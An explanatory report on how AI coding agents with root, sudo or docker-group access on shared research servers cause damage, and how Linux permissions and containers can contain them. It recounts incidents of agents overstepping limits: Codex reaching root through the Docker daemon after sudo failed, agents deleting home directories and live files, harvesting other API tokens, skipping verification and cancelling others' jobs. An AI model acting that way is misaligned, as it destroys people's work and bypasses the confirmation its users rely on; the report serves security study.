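# AI agents with root access on shared research machines: how they fail and how to contain them

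## What does it mean to give an agent root on a shared research machine?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly selects an action and receives the result until it stops. This report covers agents that act by running shell commands, the typed instructions people use to operate Linux machines. Research groups use agents to install software, repair scripts and start training runs, often on a shared research machine, which is a laboratory server or cluster where several people keep data and run jobs under separate accounts. Root is the Unix administrator account, and most of the permission checks that keep those accounts apart do not apply to it. An agent with root can therefore change or delete the work of people who have never used the agent.

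Few people explicitly give an agent root. They add a colleague to a group, turn off a password prompt or start a container, and the agent gets whatever privileges come with that change.

Suppose a laboratory of ten people shares one server with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The server has a home directory for each person, a data disk with everyone's datasets and saved models, one GPU driver and one installation of the container software Docker. One colleague's training run has occupied four of the GPUs since Monday. On Thursday a doctoral student starts an agent and asks it to set up an environment that can run her training script.

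### The agent's loop

The agent consists of a model and a harness, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes as the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages the text it receives. The model usually runs on someone else's hardware. USC CARC's user guide *AI Coding Agents* explains that the command-line tool runs on the University of Southern California's clusters under the user's account, while the model runs in the provider's cloud and receives the prompt, relevant file contents, command output and error messages.

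A model on its own produces only text. It can propose a command, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, explain, but other software has to execute it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For the student's request it would go roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the folders the agent may write to, the current directory and the student's request.
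2. The model returns a proposed command, for instance one that lists the GPUs and the driver version.
3. The harness applies its permission rules and, if they allow the command, runs it on the server as an ordinary process under the student's account.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message to the student and no further command.

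A single request can set off hundreds of commands, Bolin notes, before control returns to the user.

The model has only the text in that prompt to work from. Codex's message about the local environment gives the working directory and the type of shell, but not who else is logged in. Information about the colleague's training run reaches the model only if a command happens to print it. Long outputs may also arrive incomplete. In the hosted system that Xu and colleagues describe, the software caps each command's output, keeping the beginning and the end and cutting the middle. When a session outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. If the student began by typing "leave the driver alone", the summary may omit it.

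The student may not see each command before it runs, either. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks before file edits and shell commands. In recent versions, though, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

### Accounts, root and sudo

Linux identifies each account by a user number and sorts accounts into groups. Every file has an owner, a group and separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else to read, write or execute it. When a process (a running program) tries to open a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the process's user and group numbers against the file's permissions. The student can read a colleague's dataset if he has opened it to the group, but she can delete it only if she has write access to the directory that holds it.

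Root has user number 0. Processes running under that number bypass all kernel permission checks, according to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, part of the standard Linux reference manual. Since version 2.2 the kernel has divided root's power into separate units called capabilities, which an administrator can grant or withhold one by one, and the list shows how much the word "root" covers. On the laboratory's server, a process with the full set can:

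- read, overwrite or change the owner of any file on the local disks, whatever its permissions;
- stop any process, including the run that began on Monday;
- exceed disk quotas and alter the firewall;
- load and unload kernel modules, of which the GPU driver is one;
- reboot the machine;
- switch off the kernel's audit records, which someone might later need to find out what happened.

People rarely log in as root. They use sudo, a command that lets a permitted user run another command as root. According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, sudo by default asks for the user's own password, not root's, and then doesn't ask again in that terminal for five minutes. An administrator can remove the password requirement with the NOPASSWD tag, either for named commands or for all of them. This matters much more for an agent than for a person, because a password prompt stops the agent's loop until somebody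 types the password. With an unrestricted NOPASSWD rule, a root command that the agent proposes runs without that interruption, just as a directory listing would.

The agent can use all of this without being given permissions of its own. On Linux, a new process inherits its parent's user and group numbers, according to the Linux man page *credentials(7)*. The student's shell starts the harness, which starts the commands, so all of them run with her numbers. Nobody decides separately what the agent may do. The US National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) tells its users that coding agents "have the same permissions that you do". Anthropic similarly says that Claude Code can run any command the user could.

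Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, contrast this with older practice, in which a developer who builds a program on a software library decides what privileges the program will have. Agents such as OpenClaw and Nanobot come as complete programs and run with the full privileges of whoever launches them. Every internal stage has those privileges, including the one that checks permissions, so no further barrier inside the program contains a fault in one stage. A harness can add a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, network and processes that an agent can reach. Without a sandbox, the harness's permission rules are a check inside a program that already has all of the student's rights.

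### Containers and virtual machines

The student's script needs a particular version of Python and a dozen libraries, some of which would clash with what her colleagues use. Containers are a common solution. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, users and the network but shares the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. According to Docker's security documentation, Docker creates namespaces and control groups for each new container. Namespaces hide outside processes from those inside, while control groups track memory, processor time and disk traffic and can limit them.

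A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by software called a hypervisor. Processes in a container, by contrast, use the host's kernel and therefore its GPU driver, so the agent cannot fix a driver problem by building another container. A virtual machine can run its own driver, but in the simplest setup it needs a whole GPU to itself, which the other nine people then cannot use.

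When the agent runs a `docker` command, the command sends a request to the container daemon, the background service that creates and manages containers. The daemon carries out the request, and in a standard installation it runs as root.

Suppose the agent now builds the environment. It writes a short recipe that starts with a ready-made image (the stored file system from which containers start) and adds Python and the libraries. Each step that changes files produces a layer. The finished image is a stack of these layers on the server's disk, where other images can reuse them. When the agent starts a container from the image, the daemon adds a thin writable layer on top. Anything the agent installs in the running container goes into that layer and disappears when someone removes the container.

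Training results have to outlast the container, so they usually go in a volume or a bind mount. A volume is storage that the container system manages and can keep after the container is gone. A bind mount is a host directory made visible inside the container. The agent will probably choose a bind mount for the datasets, since they are already on the data disk and copying several terabytes would take hours. The container then works on the originals, so if a clean-up command inside it deletes a folder in the mounted directory, the folder is gone from the data disk for all ten people.

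### Four grants that people confuse

"The agent has root" can describe four different arrangements, and the user name shown in the agent's shell doesn't reliably show which one applies.

| What the agent has | User name in its shell | What it can reach on the host |
|---|---|---|
| sudo on the host, for all commands | the student's, then root for each sudo command | everything |
| Membership of the docker group | the student's | everything, by way of the daemon |
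| Root inside an ordinary container | root | whatever host directories and devices the container has received, with root's power over those files |
| Root inside a rootless container or a virtual machine | root | what the student herself can reach, or what the host shares with the virtual machine |

Membership in the `docker` group is the grant of root access most likely to go unnoticed. Administrators add people to the group so that they can run `docker` without `sudo`, which can look like a way to avoid giving them root. Docker warns in its installation guide that the group "grants root-level privileges to the user", because the daemon will attach any host directory to a container at a member's request. Permanent membership also gives every process in the member's login session access to the daemon. If the student joined the group two years ago to follow a tutorial, an agent she starts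 today can control the daemon, even though its shell runs under her ordinary user account.

Root inside an ordinary Docker container gives an agent less power than root on the host, provided that someone else started the container and the agent has no access to the Docker daemon. An agent that starts its own containers has the daemon's power, whichever user it runs as inside them. By default, Docker gives containers a reduced set of capabilities, so root inside one cannot load a kernel module, for example. But user ID 0 inside the container is also user ID 0 on the host unless an administrator turns on user ID remapping, which is off by default. If the administrator has bind-mounted the whole data disk with write access, the agent can overwrite everyone's datasets, even if the container otherwise confines it well.

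A rootless container is one that a user creates without root on the host. *Containers*, the Brown computer science department's guide to its shared machines, explains that the user can perform privileged operations inside the container, but the container process runs as that user, with no more than the user's ordinary access to files, devices and network. The student's agent could install system packages there without touching anyone else's, but it could still delete her thesis if she had mounted the folder that holds it.

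In a virtual machine the agent can also replace the driver or reboot, and the effects stay inside the virtual machine. But this separation depends on what the host shares with it. Docker notes that an administrator can share the host's entire file system with a virtual machine. An agent inside could then reach the same files as before.

### Laboratory servers and managed clusters

Who runs the machine largely determines which of these grants an agent is likely to hold. The group that buys a small laboratory server often runs it too, with a doctoral student or postdoc as part-time administrator. When someone needs a package installed, the administrator can give that person sudo in a minute and avoid later requests. After a few years most of the group may have sudo, and any of them can start an agent that has it too.

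On a managed cluster, professional staff install the system software and ordinary users do not have sudo. Users connect to login nodes, which are for light work, and submit heavy computation to a scheduler that assigns it to other nodes. According to USC CARC, thousands of people at the University of Southern California share the same file systems and a handful of login nodes. Brown's computer science department does not install Docker on its managed machines. Users who tick a box on their profile page can instead use Podman, a mostly compatible alternative with better support for rootless containers. Agents do run on managed systems, but NERSC allows agent modes without technical constraints only in isolated environments, such as a container with the network disabled and outside data mounted read-only.

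An agent on a cluster seldom has root on the host, and without root it cannot replace a driver or read other users' private files. But it has all of its user's permissions on shared project storage, which may hold several colleagues' work.

### Why people grant root

People usually give an agent root for ordinary reasons. Linux distributions install system packages into directories that only root can write to, so the student's agent may get a "permission denied" error early in its task. Her script may need a newer GPU driver. Building an image with a standard Docker installation requires access to the Docker daemon.

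An agent running unattended overnight stops at the first password prompt and waits until morning. Linuxize's *How to Run Sudo Command Without Password*, a tutorial for Linux users, lists automated scripts and software-testing pipelines as cases where people may need to skip the prompt. It also warns that an unrestricted rule removes a layer of security, because anyone who gains access to the account can then run any command as root. An agent already has access to the account, so under such a rule it can run any command as root from the start.

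Much of this work does not require root on the host. Python libraries can go into the student's home directory, and system packages into a rootless container. Podman can build images without a root daemon. If an overnight task needs one privileged command, a NOPASSWD rule can cover that command alone. But only root can replace the driver, because it belongs to the host's kernel. All ten people's GPU jobs depend on that driver, including the run that began on Monday.

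## Why does control of containers amount to control of the host?

When the student's agent runs a `docker` command, her permissions determine only whether the command can connect to the container daemon. The daemon then creates the container and attaches the host directories as root, and Linux doesn't check either step against her permissions.

### From the socket to the file system

The command and the daemon communicate through a socket, a special file that lets programs on the same machine exchange messages. Ordinary file permissions control who can use it. Root owns the socket, and the daemon gives members of the `docker` group access when it starts, according to Docker. Very early versions listened on a local network port instead, which a malicious web page could sometimes reach through the user's browser. Administrators can still make the daemon available over the network, but Docker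 then requires encryption and certificates, and it warns that containers on the machine may reach the daemon even if a firewall blocks other computers.

A standard daemon does not check the sender of a request any further, so anyone who may list the running containers may also mount the directory that holds the system's configuration. Docker therefore advises administrators to let only trusted users control the daemon. In its example, a user starts a container in which the directory `/host` is the host's top-level directory, and the container can then change the host's files without restriction. This requires no software bug. The student's agent uses the same feature to mount a dataset, and the two requests differ only in the path.

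The container can alter files that the student cannot because its process runs under a different user number. Suppose a colleague's saved model belongs to user 1004, who alone may write to it, and the student is user 1007. If her agent tries to overwrite the file directly, the kernel compares the two numbers and blocks the write. If the agent instead has the daemon start a container with the data disk mounted, and the process inside runs as user 0 (root), the kernel treats that process as the host's user 0 unless the administrator has turned on user ID remapping. Docker's default settings also let root inside a container keep the capability to bypass file permissions, so the write succeeds.

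Remapping relies on a user namespace, a kernel feature that translates user IDs inside a container to different ones on the host. User 0 in the container might be user 100000 on the host, who owns nothing on the data disk, so the kernel would block the container's write to that disk. The mapping limits a process in a container that somebody else started. It does little against an agent that controls the daemon, because the daemon still runs as root and accepts requests for containers without the mapping.

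### Membership of the docker group

Even security advice can treat the `docker` group as a milder alternative to sudo. HorseFreeGlue's *Stop Running Docker Containers as Root on Internet-Facing Hosts* (2026) deliberately creates an account without sudo, then adds it to the `docker` group "so it can manage containers without full root access". The guide also runs the processes inside its containers as a non-root user, which limits what a misbehaving program can do. But the account can also start containers that run as root with any host directory mounted.

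Removing someone from the group doesn't take effect at once. Running processes keep the groups they started with, which is why Docker tells users to sign out completely rather than just open a new terminal. If the administrator removes the student from the group at noon, an agent the student started that morning can still use the daemon in the afternoon.

Docker also describes a way to get access on demand. The student stays out of the group and types a group password to open a special shell when she needs containers. An agent she starts in an ordinary shell then has no access to the daemon. If she starts it in the special shell, it has full access, which it keeps if it is still running in the background after she closes the shell. Docker considers this method most suitable for a single-user workstation. The password is shared, so there is no record of who used it, and Docker warns against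 relying on it to contain untrusted code.

### Settings that widen a container's reach

An agent may instead run inside a container that somebody else started, with no access to the daemon. How much of the host it can reach depends on the settings that person chose. Docker warns that even the default capabilities and mounts may not fully isolate a container, and each grant below weakens the isolation further. The table assumes the agent is root inside the container and no user namespace is in place.

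| Grant | What becomes reachable | Why people choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad bind mount | every file in the mounted directory, whoever owns it | the datasets are too large to copy |
| The daemon's socket | the daemon, and through it the whole host | a program in the container has to start other containers |
| Privileged mode | all capabilities and all of the host's devices, with most default restrictions off | it clears many permission errors at once |
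| Added capabilities | depends on the capability; the broadest one includes mounting file systems | a profiler, debugger or network tool needs one |
| Host devices | the hardware itself, such as a GPU or an entire disk | training needs the GPUs |
| The host's network | the host's network interfaces, and services that accept only local connections | it avoids setting up ports, for instance in training across several machines |
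| The host's process list | the names and command lines of everyone's processes, which root can often also stop | monitoring and debugging |

A research group might mount the Docker socket in an agent's container so that the agent can build and test images from inside it. The agent then has root on the host, however tightly the group has restricted the container. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because the restriction applies to the socket file and not to the messages that pass through it. *Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents*, a blog post, describes a job queue its author once built with the socket, in which a program inside a container created a new container for each task and removed it afterwards. The author knew the risk and planned to replace the arrangement.

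People tend to choose privileged mode when something fails and the error message doesn't show which permission is missing. This can happen with a coding agent's own sandbox. On Linux, Codex builds its sandbox with a program called bubblewrap, which has to create namespaces and may be unable to do so inside a container. *fix bwrap ubuntu 24 docker codex cli*, a troubleshooting guide, discusses privileged mode as the tempting shortcut. Privileged mode may get the sandbox working, but the container no longer confines much, and any command that runs outside the sandbox has close to the full power of root on the host.

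Adding a single capability grants narrower access, though some capabilities are very broad. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting file systems and dozens of other administrative operations, and a group might add it only because a GPU profiler can't read the hardware's performance counters without it. Docker recommends removing every capability that the process doesn't need.

Some devices expose much more than others. With access to all eight GPUs, the student's agent could start a job on the four that her colleague is using, and his run might fail for lack of memory. Users with ordinary accounts on a laboratory server can usually do that already, so GPU access gives the agent little extra power. Access to a disk device gives it much more, because it exposes the disk's raw contents beneath the file system, where file permissions don't apply.

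A container that shares the host's network can reach services that accept only local connections. A colleague may have left a database or notebook server without a password, assuming that only people logged in to the machine could reach it. Sharing the host's process list makes ordinary clean-up riskier. If the agent decides to stop all Python processes, it will find those outside the container as well as its own, including, for example, a run that someone started on Monday. Whether it can stop that run depends on the host's other protections, such as AppArmor, a Linux system that restricts what individual programs can do.

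### The Codex case of May 2026

In May 2026, an agent used the daemon this way without any attacker involved. The case became widely known when thunderbong posted it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in *Codex just found a "workaround" of not having sudo on my PC*.

*Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents* gives the fullest retelling. Codex was running in the background on a user's PC, not in a live terminal session. Its task required administrator rights, so it tried sudo and then run0, a newer command for the same purpose, but both failed. It then found that the user's account belonged to the `docker` group. Codex had the Docker daemon start a container with the host's configuration directory, `/etc`, attached and writable. As root inside that container, it copied a backup of a configuration file over the live one. When the user later asked how it had done this,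 Codex reportedly replied that sudo was unavailable but that it had access to the `docker` group, which is equivalent to root.

These details come from the user, who posted about the incident on X with a screenshot. A commenter in thunderbong's thread called the case fake because the user had not published the full log. The mechanism is real, since Docker documents it, but the user's account is the only source for the failed attempts with sudo and run0, the order of the steps and the agent's explanation.

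It is also not known what the user had asked Codex to do. *Security Blind Spot of Docker Proven by AI Agents* calls it "a system debugging or automation task", which seems to be a guess. The permission settings are uncertain too. According to OpenAI, Codex by default runs commands in a constrained environment and asks for approval when a task needs more than that environment allows. One commenter assumed that the user had turned such checks off, which would fit the story, but nobody in the thread confirmed it.

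Shahin's *What Codex's 'sudo workaround' actually means for production agents* says instead that Codex added itself to the group. This is less plausible than the account in which the user was already a member, because changing group membership requires root access, which Codex didn't have.

### Had the user already granted root?

Some readers of the story concluded that Codex had bypassed a refusal. Shahin argues that the user had implicitly denied root by not granting sudo, and that Codex should have brought the choice to the user. A commenter in thunderbong's thread compared the `docker` group to passwords in an unprotected file on the desktop: leaving them there is careless, but finding them doesn't give an agent permission to use them. Another commenter had gained root the same way more than a decade earlier, as a new employee whose manager had forgotten to give him sudo on a build server,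 but he asked the manager first.

A failed sudo command doesn't always mean that the user lacks permission, however. In a background session, sudo can fail for a fully entitled user because nobody is there to type the password. Codex may have had no way to tell which had happened. That uncertainty was still a poor reason to carry on, because the password prompt lets a person confirm a privileged step, and going through the daemon bypassed that confirmation in either case.

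Other readers argued that the user had granted root long before, by joining the `docker` group. One commenter pointed out that Docker's installation doesn't add anyone to that group. The user has to do that separately, and the page with the instructions warns that the group grants root-level privileges. On this view, Codex used a right the account already had, and some commenters were pleased that it did.

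This is correct about the machine, but it doesn't show that the user had decided to give an agent root. A commenter in thunderbong's thread had worked with senior engineers who read Docker's warning and still assumed that container isolation would protect the host. Experience with Docker on a Mac may encourage that belief, because Docker runs containers there inside a virtual machine, so root in a container isn't root on the laptop. A student who learned Docker on a Mac could easily expect the same of a Linux server.

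Some users never chose to join the `docker` group. Omarchy, a Linux distribution for software developers, put its default user in the group for convenience, according to ilsoftware.it's *Omarchy, falla critica permette a qualsiasi processo di ottenere accesso root*. It did so for more than a year, in every version before 4.0.1. A researcher found that nearly every ordinary program in the desktop session had inherited the membership. An agent on such a machine would have had root even though its user had neither granted it nor read a warning.

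If the fault lies in the agent's conduct, the remedy is a model and a harness that stop when a privileged step fails. One commenter wanted the agent to report that it couldn't do the task, describe the workaround and wait for explicit consent. Another objected that this works with one agent but not with ten running at once. Shahin, who is building such a product, proposes a policy layer between the model and its tools that would bar the agent from changing group memberships, installing packages or raising its effective user ID (the user number that the kernel checks). These rules might well have missed the Codex case. On the more plausible account, Codex changed no group membership, and its own process kept the user's ID throughout, because the daemon did the privileged work. A policy therefore has to treat access to the daemon as root access.

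An agent that can reach the Docker daemon can also get around a sandbox's limits. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes defaults that allow writing only in the workspace and disable network access. These limits apply to the commands that Codex starts, but not to the Docker daemon, which was already running. The sandbox therefore has to keep Codex's commands from reaching the daemon's socket.

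If the fault lies in the access granted to the agent, the administrator can keep the account that runs it out of the `docker` group and provide containers that don't depend on a root daemon. On a shared machine, this should come first. One commenter thought what Codex did was acceptable if the user had asked it to restore the file from its backup, which is reasonable on a personal computer. But on the laboratory's server, `/etc` holds the settings for all ten people, and the student can't consent for the other nine. OpenAI makes a related argument for sandboxes, which let the user rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

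The agent's conduct still matters after the administrator has corrected the group list. Shahin notes that a typical machine offers other routes to the same privileges, including scheduled jobs that run under another account. Few part-time administrators will have found them all. If the agent stops and reports when a privileged command fails, the administrator has a chance to decide what to do before the agent uses one of these routes.

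## How do agents with root cause damage when nobody is attacking?

The Codex agent that reached root through the `docker` group reportedly replaced one configuration file. Other agents have deleted whole home directories with only ordinary user permissions, and one with sudo left its owner's computer unable to start. No evidence of an attacker has emerged in any of these cases.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the permission system of its coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

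- Overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by deleting something that was in the way.
- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- Prompt injection: instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page redirect the agent.
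- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

The first two account for nearly everything below, and they need different remedies. Telling an agent to ask before going further may restrain an overeager one, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that has misread the situation has no reason to ask.

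Users described most of these incidents online, and outsiders have rarely been able to check the details. Anthropic's examples come from its own incident log. Spectacular cases are also more likely to spread, so although these cases show how damage happens, they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Continuing past the task

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, wanted to log in to his desktop computer from his laptop but didn't know the desktop's address on the local network. On the laptop, he ran an agent he had written, a few hundred lines of Python around Anthropic's model Claude, and asked it to find the desktop and connect as the user `buck` with SSH, the standard program for remote login. He then walked away and forgot about it, according to his post, which Neowin reproduced in *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode,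 installs updates that the PC could never reboot*.

The agent searched the network, found the desktop and logged in, which completed the task. It needed no password because Shlegeris had set up SSH keys, and the account had sudo on the desktop, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*. When Shlegeris came back ten minutes later, the agent had gone on to inspect the system and upgrade its software, including the Linux kernel. The upgrade was slow, so the agent had investigated why. It then concluded that the machine still lacked the new kernel and edited the configuration of GRUB, the program that loads the kernel at start-up. Shlegeris was amused and let it continue. The agent rebooted the desktop, which did not start again. Shlegeris doesn't mention a repair in his post.

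Some Slashdot commenters doubted the story because a successful upgrade should have installed the new kernel. Others replied that many Linux systems install a new kernel without making it the default. A computer also keeps running its old kernel until it restarts, and the agent could have mistaken this for a failed upgrade. Shlegeris published a log of the session, so this case is better documented than most.

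The upgrade looks like plain overeager behaviour. Shlegeris told The Register that he had expected the agent to find the computer and stop. But a Slashdot commenter quoted his standing instructions, which said that the agent didn't need to ask before installing software and should continue without his help wherever it could. Shlegeris hadn't asked for an upgrade, but he had waived the confirmation that might have stopped it. The same commenter noted that the desktop's login message had announced 227 available updates. This message may have led the agent to upgrade, much as a prompt injection could, though nobody had planted it.

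An agent can also overreach within the task. In a case from Anthropic's log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are parallel lines of work in the version-control system Git. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched some of their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, but it also says that the agent misinterpreted the instruction, which sounds more like a mistake. The agent would have issued the same command whether it recognised that colleagues used those branches, which would be overreach, or took them for the user's own, which would be a mistake.

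### A wrong path

Agents usually delete files with `rm`. The `-r` option removes directories and everything in them, and `-f` skips confirmation. The deleted files don't go to the trash.

Before the shell starts `rm`, it rewrites the command in a step called shell expansion. It replaces a `~` at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory, a `*` with the names of all matching files, and a variable such as `$TARGET` with its value. `rm` receives only the resulting list of paths, with no record of which ones somebody typed in full and which came from a single character.

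In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project on a Mac. The agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items were project folders, but the shell expanded `~/` to the user's home directory, which held the desktop, documents, downloads, stored passwords and Claude Code's own credentials. Claude later identified the command from a log, and the user included it in the post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, helped spread the story by quoting that passage the next day.

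The poster asked whether the loss could be reversed. Docker, in an article promoting its own sandbox product, says it could not, because the Mac's solid-state drive had already cleared the freed space. Docker also offers three guesses about why the agent added `~/`: it may have understood the clean-up to include the home directory, meant the characters as a harmless separator, or copied a pattern from its training data. The first would be overeager behaviour and the others mistakes, but nobody has established which is right.

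Ten days earlier, another user had reported a similar loss with a clearer cause. According to Docker, Claude Code had mistakenly created a directory literally named `~`. This can happen because the shell expands `~` to the path of the home directory but many other programs don't, so a program that receives `~/results` as plain text may create a folder called `~`. Later the agent tried to remove the stray directory by running `rm -rf ~`, but because the `~` wasn't in quotation marks, the shell replaced it with the path of the real home directory.

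A third report, filed by the developer Mike Wolak in October 2025, shows what such a command can delete under an ordinary account. Claude Code had started a deletion at `/`, the top of the file system, on Ubuntu Linux running inside Windows. Wolak's log contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, which hold the system's programs, start-up files and settings. The operating system blocked those deletions, but every file that belonged to the user was gone. According to Docker, Wolak had not turned off Claude Code's approval prompts.

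Users of other companies' agents have reported the same kind of accident. In August 2025, fegome90-cmd reported losing a home directory on a Mac, with no backup, while using the coding tool Cursor (*Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*). The reply on Cursor's forum recommended running commands automatically only in an isolated environment.

An agent can also misread a correct path. In August 2026 a Windows user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent was apparently working in a Unix-style shell, where the Windows folder `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. It took this unfamiliar path for a backup it had misplaced, and deleted the user's actual profile while trying to correct the error. The agent then replied "Sorry, typo," according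 to the user, who is the only source for the incident.

### Links that lead out of the folder

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The developer had explicitly told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *I broke something*. Ten of eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called a mirror.

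The project's own script couldn't refresh the old mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to clear it out. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* explains that the agent's script protected junctions at the top level but not those in folders further down. The script followed the unprotected junctions and deleted the files it found there. Of the 55,550 files it removed, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the rest were live.

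The deletion also damaged the folder where Git keeps the project's history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore the files. The developer admitted to not having used GitHub, which would have held a copy elsewhere, and the reports describe no recovery. This account comes entirely from a Reddit post that the developer later deleted.

The deletion closely fits Anthropic's description of an honest mistake, because the agent treated the live files as part of a test copy. A stricter instruction to leave the originals alone would probably not have helped, since every path the script deleted began with the name of the mirror.

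On Linux the nearest equivalent is a symbolic link, a small file that contains the path of another file or directory. `rm` handles these more safely. Suppose the student's project folder contains a link called `data` that points to a shared dataset. `rm -rf data` removes only the link, but `rm -rf data/*` deletes the dataset's contents, because the shell follows the link when it expands the `*` and gives `rm` the paths of the files in the dataset. A clean-up script that enters every folder it finds can also follow the link and delete those files.

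Bind mounts carry the same risk and are harder to notice, because the mounted directory looks like an ordinary one and there is no link to check for. `rm --one-file-system` skips directories on other file systems, but it doesn't skip a bind mount from the same file system.

### A test that deletes the real thing

In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026), a developer, describes losing his home directory while one of his agents was building a fix for a disk-space problem. His agents kept filling his disk by leaving gigabytes of files in `/tmp`, the Linux directory for temporary data. He asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which would disappear afterwards.

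Some agents stayed open for a week, so Fable wrote a script to detect which ones were still running. Guillemot told it that the script seemed over-complicated, and Fable started a critical review of its own design, which he hadn't requested. The review twice set off Anthropic's safety classifier, and the harness switched first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that if `/tmp` contained a symbolic link, the clean-up might delete data somewhere else. It wrote a deletion script that would work only inside `/tmp`. To prove that the script refused to delete anything elsewhere, Opus 4.8 ran it with the home directory as the target.

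Accounts differ on what went wrong next. Guillemot wrote that the safeguard didn't work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the safeguard correctly identified the home directory as dangerous to delete. The test's clean-up step then used the same variable name as the test. The variable apparently still held the home directory's path, so the clean-up deleted the directory. In both accounts, the agent used a real home directory for a test that needed only an empty folder.

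By the time Guillemot stopped the process, it had deleted the 700 GB of data but left `/tmp` full of the files he had wanted to remove. He had no daily backup, but much of his code was on GitHub, and fragments of other files remained in Git, session logs and temporary folders. He used Codex to piece the fragments together and recovered most of his data.

Tom's Hardware suggests that Fable might have caught the error if the harness had not switched to a weaker model. That is possible but untested. The deletion was a mistake, and the unrequested review was overeager, though it did uncover the problem with links.

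### Guessing which job to stop

A user of a computing cluster at Anthropic told an agent, "cancel my job". The agent listed the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. Anthropic does not report whether the attempt succeeded or whose job it was, but notes that the job could have been somebody else's.

The user had authorised a cancellation, so the agent overreached only by choosing which job to cancel without confirming it. Names are a poor way to identify jobs, because researchers often submit a series of runs whose names differ by one number or reuse a name from a shared script. A scheduler's job list normally shows each job's owner and job number. The agent could have narrowed the list to the user's own jobs and, if several remained, asked which one to cancel.

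An agent can act too broadly even when its target is clearly identified. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a researcher who asked an earlier version of that model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

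### Working around an error

Several of these accidents began with an ordinary failure. The mirror script couldn't refresh the mirror, and in the Codex case sudo didn't work. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) calls unsafe or harmful behaviour an "accidental meltdown" when it follows a harmless error in the agent's environment, such as a missing file or a wrong setting. The paper reports that agents built on the best current models keep going after such errors and look for another way to finish the task.

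This persistence is useful when a library fails to install and the agent finds a compatible version. It is riskier when the error comes from an access control. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task. It began searching environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) and configuration files for other API tokens (passwords that programs use) instead of asking the user for access. A token found this way may work, but it may have been issued for a different purpose. In another case, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent repeated it with an option that skipped verification.

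Agents have gone beyond searching for credentials to using and uploading them. American Bazaar, a news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 used a GitHub token that was not its own and a Slack token from its environment. In Anthropic's log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

A token can also give an agent power over systems where it has no root account. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a founder writing as lifeof_jer reported that an agent had deleted a company's main database and its volume-level backups with one request to the hosting provider.

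The search for tokens is a clear example of overeager behaviour, because the agent pursued the user's goal with access the user never offered. Every case in this section can be explained without assuming a misaligned model. The deletions had no visible benefit for the agent, and the agent that destroyed the mirror immediately told its user that it had broken something. This is weak evidence about the model's aims, but it fits a mistake better than a hidden goal.

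### What root would have added

Only Shlegeris's agent clearly had root. The others appear to have had ordinary user permissions, although some reports are unclear about this. The table shows what root would have changed if the same incidents had happened on the laboratory's server.

| Case | Rights the agent had | What root would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop | sudo | nothing, as it already had root; without sudo it could not have upgraded the kernel or edited GRUB's settings |
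| Wolak's deletion from `/` | a user's | the operating system and everyone else's files |
| Home directories named by `~` | a user's | little, if the command still named the same directory |
| Junctions in the mirror | apparently a user's | colleagues' files behind the links, whatever their permissions |
| Guillemot's home directory | apparently a user's | little for the home directory, but colleagues' files in `/tmp` |
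| "cancel my job" | not stated | the power to cancel anyone's job |

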